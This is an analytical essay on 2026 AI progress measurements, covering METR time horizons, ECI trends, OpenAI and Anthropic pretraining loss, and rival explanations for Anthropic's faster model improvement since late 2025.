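METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that METR found some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

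This is the latest evidence that parity has not stopped progress, but it is weaker evidence of how fast progress is going. Doubling every seven months is also exponential growth, so a return to the old trend would fit that description too. Showing that the faster trend has continued would require a doubling time that stays near four months on tasks the newest models don't already solve.

Models did much worse where the work took judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI ability, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Epoch's finding on WeirdML, since RL works best where a program can check the answer, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. However, a weak result at one moment doesn't show how fast models are improving. They may be improving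 quickly at such work from a low starting point, and only repeated measurements could show whether they are.

### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

Every comparison of slopes assumes that a one-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that a model moving from 140 to 150 on the ECI improves as much as one moving from 150 to 160.

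If points near 160 are easier to gain than points near 140, progress has slowed since 2024 despite the steady slope, and if they are harder to gain, it has sped up. This uncertainty affects the September 2024 jump less, because the jump is measured by comparing reasoning models with others that came out at about the same time and had fairly similar scores.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty for an AI will keep rising steadily with human time beyond METR's longest existing tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If difficulty rose very little between a day and a week of human work, a model that reached one-day tasks would soon manage one-week tasks, and the time horizon would appear to take off. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the time horizon would appear to level off. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with each new set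 of tasks, which would show either pattern directly.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticizes these trends by comparing them with real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI, and compares the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time inside each company with the length implied by benchmarks. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the benchmark figure, converted from ECI scores, is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

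The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models, so comparing the companies' models with a stronger one had made the ratios about four times larger. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR reports on its results page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to range over several orders of magnitude.

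The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that the AI can't do at any length, perhaps because it lacks access to a file or a system. If a fraction $q$ of tasks is like this, the model has to succeed at a rate of $0.8/(1-q)$ on the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon. With $q$ at 10%, the 80% horizon is about half as long as it would otherwise be. At 19% it is about 1/32 as long, and at 20% it is zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers, but a modest number of such tasks could account for a gap as large as the one he found.

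A constant gap would change how impressive today's models are but not the trend, so Naam's claim about growth matters more here. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, benchmarks overstate the pace of useful progress, and forecasts of when AI will do most research need to assume a lower growth rate, whatever happens to RL compute.

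Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. Evidence from Anthropic might help, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures can't yet show whether parity slowed real work, because the growth Naam measures starts in June 2026, after the fastest rise in RL compute had ended.

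## The return of pretraining gains in 2026

The ECI and METR's time horizon both score finished models, so either trend can stay steady while the source of the gains changes. Pretraining loss helps separate gains from pretraining and gains from RL, because developers measure it on the base model, before any RL. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026. OpenAI's loss had barely moved for almost three years and then began to fall quickly.

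### What pretraining loss isolates

To measure loss, a developer gives the base model text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the $i$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is $(0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.03$. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

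The two things that set reasoning models apart hardly affect loss. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the RL stage. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower it either, according to the summary of OpenAI's figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Loss doesn't perfectly separate pretraining gains from RL gains, because companies can pretrain a new model on text that an RL-trained model wrote. A fall in loss may therefore be partly due to earlier RL. But if loss stays flat while benchmark scores climb, most of the gain must have come from something other than better prediction.

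### OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to support a proposal that companies define shared safety limits partly in terms of loss. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The last column below converts each loss to a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean, $e^{-L}$).

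| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct 100-token continuation about three million ($e^{15}$) times more probable.

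Nearly all of the fall in loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in loss, and that the gains resumed with GPT-5.3. An exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5.

The flat stretch fits what many people suspected at the time. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* relayed reports that pretraining was giving disappointing returns, perhaps because companies were running out of good text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* described an end to the era of pretraining scaling, with RL taking its place. That was about right for the models OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, but it was wrong as a forecast.

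OpenAI may have learned more about pretraining in those years even though loss stayed flat. A company can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run and to train with RL.

### How much came after pretraining

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's later data gives o3 a score of 147, so the gap is 20 to 22 points. At non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, that gap is more than three years of progress, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

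Lorica credits much of the gain to RL, but RL compute was only one of the differences between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o answers immediately, whereas o3 first writes a long chain of reasoning. Longer answers may account for much of the gap, as they did in Ord's comparison of two Claude models. OpenAI had also trained o3 to use tools, and had almost a year to improve its post-training data and methods. The 20 points are therefore an upper limit on the contribution of RL compute. The base models may also have differed in ways that a test on code wouldn't reveal.

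In a comparison of many models, everything after pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the gains. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their base models' loss and their release dates. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The remaining 6.4 points presumably came with lower loss.

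OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 were more lopsided. Its standard models gained about 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and lower loss contributed almost none of that. Ivanov found a much lower rate at fixed loss for open-weight models, even though their developers can copy the answers of stronger models. A burst of RL growth from a low base could explain this difference, but so could better training methods at OpenAI.

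### The break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend put the later fall at four to ten times the earlier rate (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

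Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, but in almost three years at the old one. But nobody knows what a model with that loss could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the 0.76 model in the autumn of 2026, loss fell by 0.23, an average of about 0.06 a year. Steady improvement at that rate would have brought OpenAI to the same loss. The data could therefore show either a new, much steeper trend or a long stall followed by a return to the earlier path. As with the ECI, fitting connected line segments would make a sudden jump look like a steep slope.

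### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that pretraining gains returned because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than it had used for its last successful scale-up, so it could follow Spud with larger runs a few months apart. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out, but acknowledges that it may not be true.

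More compute could explain the size of the fall by itself. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of avoidable loss, meaning loss above the level that no model could beat. That level is unknown for OpenAI's code. If it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes roughly 5 to 12 times as much compute. GPT-4 used around $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates $3 \times 10^{26}$ for GPT-4.5, assuming that 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed. That is already 15 times as much. (The formula comes from ordinary text, so it may not suit code.)

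The main thing to explain, then, is the timing. GPT-4.5 had the compute in early 2025 but apparently stayed well above 0.76, which suggests that something in the run worked poorly, as gw's account would predict. Hardware probably contributed to the delay too. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* points out that the eight-chip servers available until 2025 each held 1.5 terabytes of memory, so a few of them together could handle long reasoning on models of 1 to 3 trillion parameters. The racks that replaced them hold 13.7 terabytes each. Before the racks arrived, a company could pretrain a very large model but had trouble running RL on it, so it had less reason to pretrain one.

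The timing makes AI-assisted research a weaker explanation for the break itself. According to gw, outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months. A model released in March 2026 therefore probably started training before the end of 2025, and its designers must have settled on its methods even earlier, when AI agents were much weaker. AI could have contributed more to the runs later in 2026, and the work suits it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find just by testing alternatives.

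Ord suspects that the shape of the curve partly comes from how loss was measured. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and recent models are trained more heavily on code, so they could improve on this test without becoming better at predicting text in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Ivanov's results partly address the concern about code, because the relation between loss and ECI was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. But he tested open-weight models, and OpenAI could have shifted its training towards code more abruptly than their developers did.

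Changes in how models split text into tokens are another possible source of error. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of $0.91/0.95 = 0.96$ per token, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change of this size would have hidden a real improvement of about 0.05 in 2024, making the stall look longer than it was. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

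### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, are useful because they come from a different company and different data. According to Techkoll, METR's update to its November analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly.

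gw's explanation predicts the smaller break at Anthropic, which hadn't stalled. That break also makes a pure artefact less likely, since a quirk of OpenAI's test set wouldn't show up in Anthropic's data. A shared cause, such as better hardware or the AI-assisted research that METR has studied at Anthropic, could still explain some of the speed-up at both companies. But most of the sevenfold change at OpenAI probably reflects how little its loss improved beforehand.

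### Why capability scores show no matching break

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as further evidence that progress is accelerating, but neither the ECI nor METR's own combined score, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a possible explanation. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so scores can rise when models get better at using many output tokens, even if loss doesn't improve, and the balance between lower loss and better token use has changed over time at OpenAI. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

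If lower loss began to add several points a year in 2026 and the total kept rising at the same pace, the gains from everything else must have shrunk. This would happen if gains from RL slowed after parity and gains from pretraining replaced some of them. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that in earlier years large-scale RL brought large gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

The gain from better pretraining could also be too small so far to produce a visible break. If it had added 5 points a year from February, it would have raised scores by less than 4 points by mid-November, and the 90% interval around a recent model's score can be more than 6 points wide. Lower loss on OpenAI's code may also raise ECI scores less than Ivanov's figures for open-weight models suggest.

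### How pretraining could hide a slowdown in RL

OpenAI set most of the ECI records between late 2024 and mid-2026, so its flat loss is good evidence about the frontier in the first half of that period. The earlier estimates of RL's share, between a fifth and a little over half, depend on everything else having kept improving at its old rate. But pretraining had nearly stopped contributing at OpenAI, so growth in RL compute could explain more than half of the gains there, although better RL methods and longer answers also account for some of them. On this point the evidence favours the catch-up reading.

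It also shows why that interpretation is hard to confirm from capability scores. The table uses OpenAI's 11.5 points a year and assumes that growth in RL compute contributes a fifth as much after parity as it did before.

| Share of earlier progress due to growth in RL compute | Points a year lost after parity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 |
| 75% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 9.2 |

In Ivanov's data, falling loss accounts for about 6.4 points a year. If pretraining gains returned at that rate, they would completely hide the slowdown for any share up to about 70%. RL's contribution could therefore have fallen a lot even though OpenAI's standard models have gained a steady 12 points a year since GPT-5. The offset might be even larger, because a better base model also gains more from the same RL, as Shen and colleagues found in chess.

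People who hold the new-trend reading can fairly reply that, as they expected, one source of progress weakened and another replaced it. Whether pretraining can keep progress at the faster rate depends on how long its gains last.

### Whether pretraining is catching up too

If gw is right, much of the fall in 2026 came from advantages that OpenAI can use only once. It had a backlog of research, and once that is used up, new methods will arrive only as fast as researchers find them. It also had far more computing power than its pretraining runs were using. Once the runs are as large as the company can afford, they will grow only as fast as its total compute, about fourfold a year. The larger memory of the new racks was also a single step, and *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* predicts the next tenfold step in 2028.

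The table gives a rough estimate of how much this would slow the fall in loss. It uses the same formula as before, a starting loss of 0.76, and eightfold annual growth in effective compute, with compute growing fourfold and better methods making it twice as productive each year.

| Assumed unavoidable loss | Fall in the next year with eightfold growth | Growth needed to repeat a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
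| 0.3 | 0.14 | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 23-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 160-fold |

In the first row, OpenAI could almost keep its 2026 pace for another year, while in the last row the pace halves. All three rates are several times the 2022–2025 rate of 0.022 a year. If compute and methods keep improving at these rates, pretraining should contribute more from now on than it did while OpenAI's loss was flat, even if the recent fall in loss is mostly a recovery.

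That condition may fail for data. Patel and Han took one model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Without the better data, the gain would have been about 1.2-fold a year. Companies can filter a fixed supply of web text only so far, so continued gains may depend on text written by models. Patel and Han did not test whether such text helps, but they see no particular reason to think it has stopped helping. They also warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

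Pachocki expects progress to speed up. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The break in 2026 only weakly supports this, because ordinary research and unused compute can explain most of it. A similarly fast fall in 2027 would be much stronger evidence, since OpenAI would by then have used up most of its backlog.

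## Rival explanations of Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, which allowed the closest look so far at whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was now the main reason. The same measurements also fit another explanation, that Anthropic is getting the gains from reasoning RL that OpenAI began to get a year earlier. METR's explanation supports a lasting faster trend, but if the alternative is right, the fast pace could end once Anthropic's RL compute stops catching up.

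### What METR measured and what Anthropic redacted

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

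The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the earlier one. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

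The result depends a good deal on the analysis. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI had already sped up by late 2024, so most of the comparison period was already fast for the industry as a whole.

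METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favours a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

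Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree less about the size of the speed-up than their public wording suggests.

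### The same gain, a year later

In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argued that Anthropic's faster progress is a delayed gain from RL. The industry's record ECI score started rising about twice as fast in 2024, but nostalgebraist argues that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then held most of the records, so its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. This change is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary ECI without any internal data.

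Each company has therefore sped up once. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration, we might expect one of them to have doubled its pace twice, but neither has. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why the 2025 acceleration needs a different explanation.

Kaplan's figures give the catch-up explanation some support. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 points a year, at nearly constant pretraining loss. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140 show a gain of only 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year. Anthropic gained less from the early period of reasoning RL, so it could have had more gains left to make.

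However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break. A late catch-up could therefore explain the break only if it came from RL on a much larger scale, or a much better version of it, rather than from adopting the method for the first time.

The size of Anthropic's speed-up is also a problem for the comparison. Growth in RL compute should add points to a company's yearly progress, and there is no obvious reason for it to double the earlier rate. The 2024 break added 7 or 8 ECI points a year to the record, while Anthropic's added about 14 AECI points. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) gives Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5.2 as 173, against 179.4 on Anthropic's scale, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. The gap between the two models is therefore about 15% larger on Anthropic's scale, so 14 of its points are worth about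 12 of Epoch's. That is still about 50% more than OpenAI's gain. But the two gains are about equal at the lower end of METR's interval, and a stronger base model may get more from the same RL.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out a late RL gain. If pretraining stayed the same size while RL went from using 2% as much compute as pretraining in October 2025 to using the same amount a year later, RL compute would grow fiftyfold, but total training compute would only double. That is slower than the usual fourfold yearly growth, so the total wouldn't look unusual.

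METR probably had the data to check for a late surge in RL, and its staff still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measures of RL and training compute "in each domain" among the things it saw. This access is the best reason to give METR's view more weight than the public evidence alone would justify.

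### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what METR's conclusion implies about Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. AI has sped up only the methods, so they have to improve by more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Let $g_C$ and $g_A$ be the yearly growth of compute and of methods before the speed-up, in orders of magnitude. If AI makes overall progress $s$ times as fast, methods have to improve $m$ times as fast, where

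$$m = s + (s-1)\,\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

For a doubling, $m$ is 3 if compute and methods previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each. Improving methods $m$ times as fast with the same experiment compute then takes $m^2$ times as much labour, which is 4 to 9 times as much if $m$ is 2 to 3. She raises her estimate for the present to about 10 times, because a company that finds ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster.

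Ten times the labour here means every researcher thinks, codes and holds meetings ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure.

The agreement is less impressive if AI's contribution was smaller than METR thinks. The table applies Cotra's method to smaller speed-ups, assuming that compute and methods previously contributed equally and leaving out her adjustment for harder ideas.

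| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2.0 times | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |

The 1.7 row is the estimate that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number. The estimate surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November under 4%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

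The other evidence on labour is weaker than the 12-fold reports. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that labour had sped up even fourfold by then.

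Doubling labour would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. The true figure supports METR's attribution only if it is much closer to what staff report than to Kwa's lower bound. The required figure also depends on Cotra's assumption that output grows with the square root of labour. If output grew only with the cube root, because experiments constrained it more, doubling the overall pace would take 27 times the labour, which is more than even staff report.

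Another difficulty is that models take months to design and train, so AI agents could have started the speed-up only if they were already useful well before October 2025. METR accepts that other factors mattered then. Lifland and colleagues also tried setting AI's contribution at 1.2 times in May 2026, only about a quarter of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Something else must then have supplied most of the extra progress in the first half of the period and faded as AI took over, with the total still looking much like a straight line. This is possible, and a late RL gain that slowed once Anthropic reached parity would fit well, so METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about different months.

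### A jump from larger models

Part of the speed-up may come from a one-time increase in model size. Anthropic calculated that its Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier models. Opus 4.7, released afterwards, scored only about one point above that trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the jump. Mythos might be a fluke, or a catch-up by a company that had been lagging on the ECI. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, bringing forward progress it would otherwise have made later. The model might have learned general agentic skills, which would let progress on agentic tasks keep accelerating. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought a fluke or a compute jump was most plausible.

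Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. The relation that Ho and colleagues measured for Llama models implies that five times the training compute adds about 6 points. Size alone could account for the whole jump, although the Llama figure is rough.

A jump in size less easily explains what came next. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone fitted a one-time step at Mythos followed by the old rate, but that Anthropic's internal models no longer fit that pattern. Including recent internal models raised METR's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The new slope was still 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. METR's 1.9 therefore probably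 comes partly from a jump in size and partly from a real acceleration. These are quick fits to a handful of models, so the exact split is very uncertain.

The smaller Opus models also improved quickly after Mythos, at almost 35 points a year on dprkay's chart. Anthropic may have trained them on Mythos's answers. If so, a one-time increase in model size could have raised the scores of several later models and look like a faster trend for a year or so.

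The pace shows no sign of slowing in the newest data. Kaplan's article of 4 December gives an AECI of 186.3 for an internal model from November, about 7 points above Fable 5.2. Commenters on Lifland's page put the model 4.5 points above the best internal model of September, a rate of about 27 points a year. 机器之心 notes that the November model's pretraining loss also fell sharply.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

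OpenAI is a useful check because its agents are nearly as good as Anthropic's and it has published much more about how its agents affect research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

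Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads this report as evidence against METR's attribution. Researchers' token use had grown by about 900% since July, and code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 argues that if AI were doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing something similar, unless the two companies use AI in entirely different ways.

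A flat number of experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Cotra's calculation already assumes that AI doesn't relax this limit. Researchers with more help from AI could still choose better experiments or make fewer mistakes setting them up. But that would require AI to contribute to research judgement as well as coding, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

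The task figures suggest a modest speed-up. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, researchers would finish it all $1/(1-0.46) = 1.85$ times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do 90% of the work. This estimate could be too high or too low, since people hand over the tasks that suit agents best but also get help on tasks that agents can't finish alone. Still, 1.85 is much closer to Kwa's lower bound than to the 12-fold speed-up reported from Anthropic, and in Cotra's model it makes overall progress a little under 1.2 times as fast.

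An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in OpenAI's scores. Its standard models were gaining about 12 ECI points a year up to the summer of 2026, and a rate 1.2 times as fast would be about 14. Their steady pace is good evidence that AI had not doubled OpenAI's progress by then, but it is also consistent with a smaller contribution. The heaviest use of agents also came after July, too late to have affected most of the models released so far.

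Anthropic could be further ahead in using AI for research. Naam has called on it to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published, which would show whether Anthropic's agents complete a much larger share of the work.

### What each explanation implies for 2027

The table sets out what should happen if one cause explains nearly all of Anthropic's speed-up.

| Main cause | Other companies | Industry record | Anthropic's gain in the next year |
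|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Speed up as their agents take on more of the research, OpenAI for a second time | Keeps getting steeper | About 29 AECI points or more if AI's help keeps growing |
| Reasoning RL arriving late | No second speed-up at OpenAI | Follows Anthropic's line while Anthropic leads | About 29 points if the faster pace lasts, nearer 15 if it ends at parity |
| Larger models | Each jumps when it releases a much larger model | Steps up, then returns to its old slope | About 15 points |

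The industry record seems to have sped up again. Epoch's score for Fable 5.2 is 10.5 points higher than its score for Fable 5, which came out five months earlier. That is a gain of about 25 points a year. The trend for reasoning models since 2024 would have reached only about 168 by early November. But the faster rise doesn't help distinguish AI-assisted research from late RL as the cause of Anthropic's progress, because Anthropic now holds the record and either one would make its scores rise quickly.

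Anthropic's scores in 2027 may not distinguish between these explanations either. From 186.3, another year at the current pace would bring its best internal model to about 215 in November 2027, while a year at the old pace would bring it to about 201. A score near 201 would count against a lasting acceleration from AI, but 215 would fit both AI-assisted research and an RL gain that persists as OpenAI's has. But by Cotra's reasoning, the pace could fall even if AI had caused all of the speed-up, because AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster rate.

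Figures for Anthropic's RL compute on each model since 2024 would be far more informative. If that compute rose steeply from late 2025 and has since levelled off, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely. If it grew steadily, a late RL gain could have come only from better methods.

An analyst could already use the loss and AECI figures that Kaplan published for the same models to measure how fast scores rose at a fixed loss, as Ivanov did for open-weight models. If late RL explains the faster progress, that rate should have jumped in late 2025. If most of the extra gain instead came with lower loss, RL was not the main direct cause, and better pretraining methods or larger models would be more likely causes. A second speed-up at OpenAI would favour AI-assisted research only if it were too large to be explained by the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining.

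None of these measurements directly shows how much AI helps. A company could test this by choosing research projects at random, limiting their staff to models from a year earlier, and comparing how long similar work takes with and without the newer models. Anthropic would lose some progress on the restricted projects. If work on them took twice as long, AI would be multiplying the overall pace by closer to 1.2 than 2, and most of Anthropic's speed-up would need another explanation.

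## What rate of progress forecasts should assume after parity

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether AI-assisted research, late RL gains or larger models explain the company's recent pace. But forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires assuming a rate of progress. For the ECI, the usual assumptions are about 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, and about 14, the rate since reasoning models arrived.

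### Progress as a sum of four terms

The earlier formula for yearly progress combined RL compute, pretraining compute and better methods. With a separate term for inference compute, it becomes:

$$\Delta C = k_P\,g_P + k_R\,g_R + k_I\,g_I + k_A\,g_A$$

$P$ and $R$ still stand for pretraining and RL compute. $I$ stands for inference compute per task, and $A$ stands for algorithms, which here include better training data. Each return $k$ is now measured in ECI points per tenfold increase. For algorithms, a tenfold increase means reaching the same result with a tenth of the compute.

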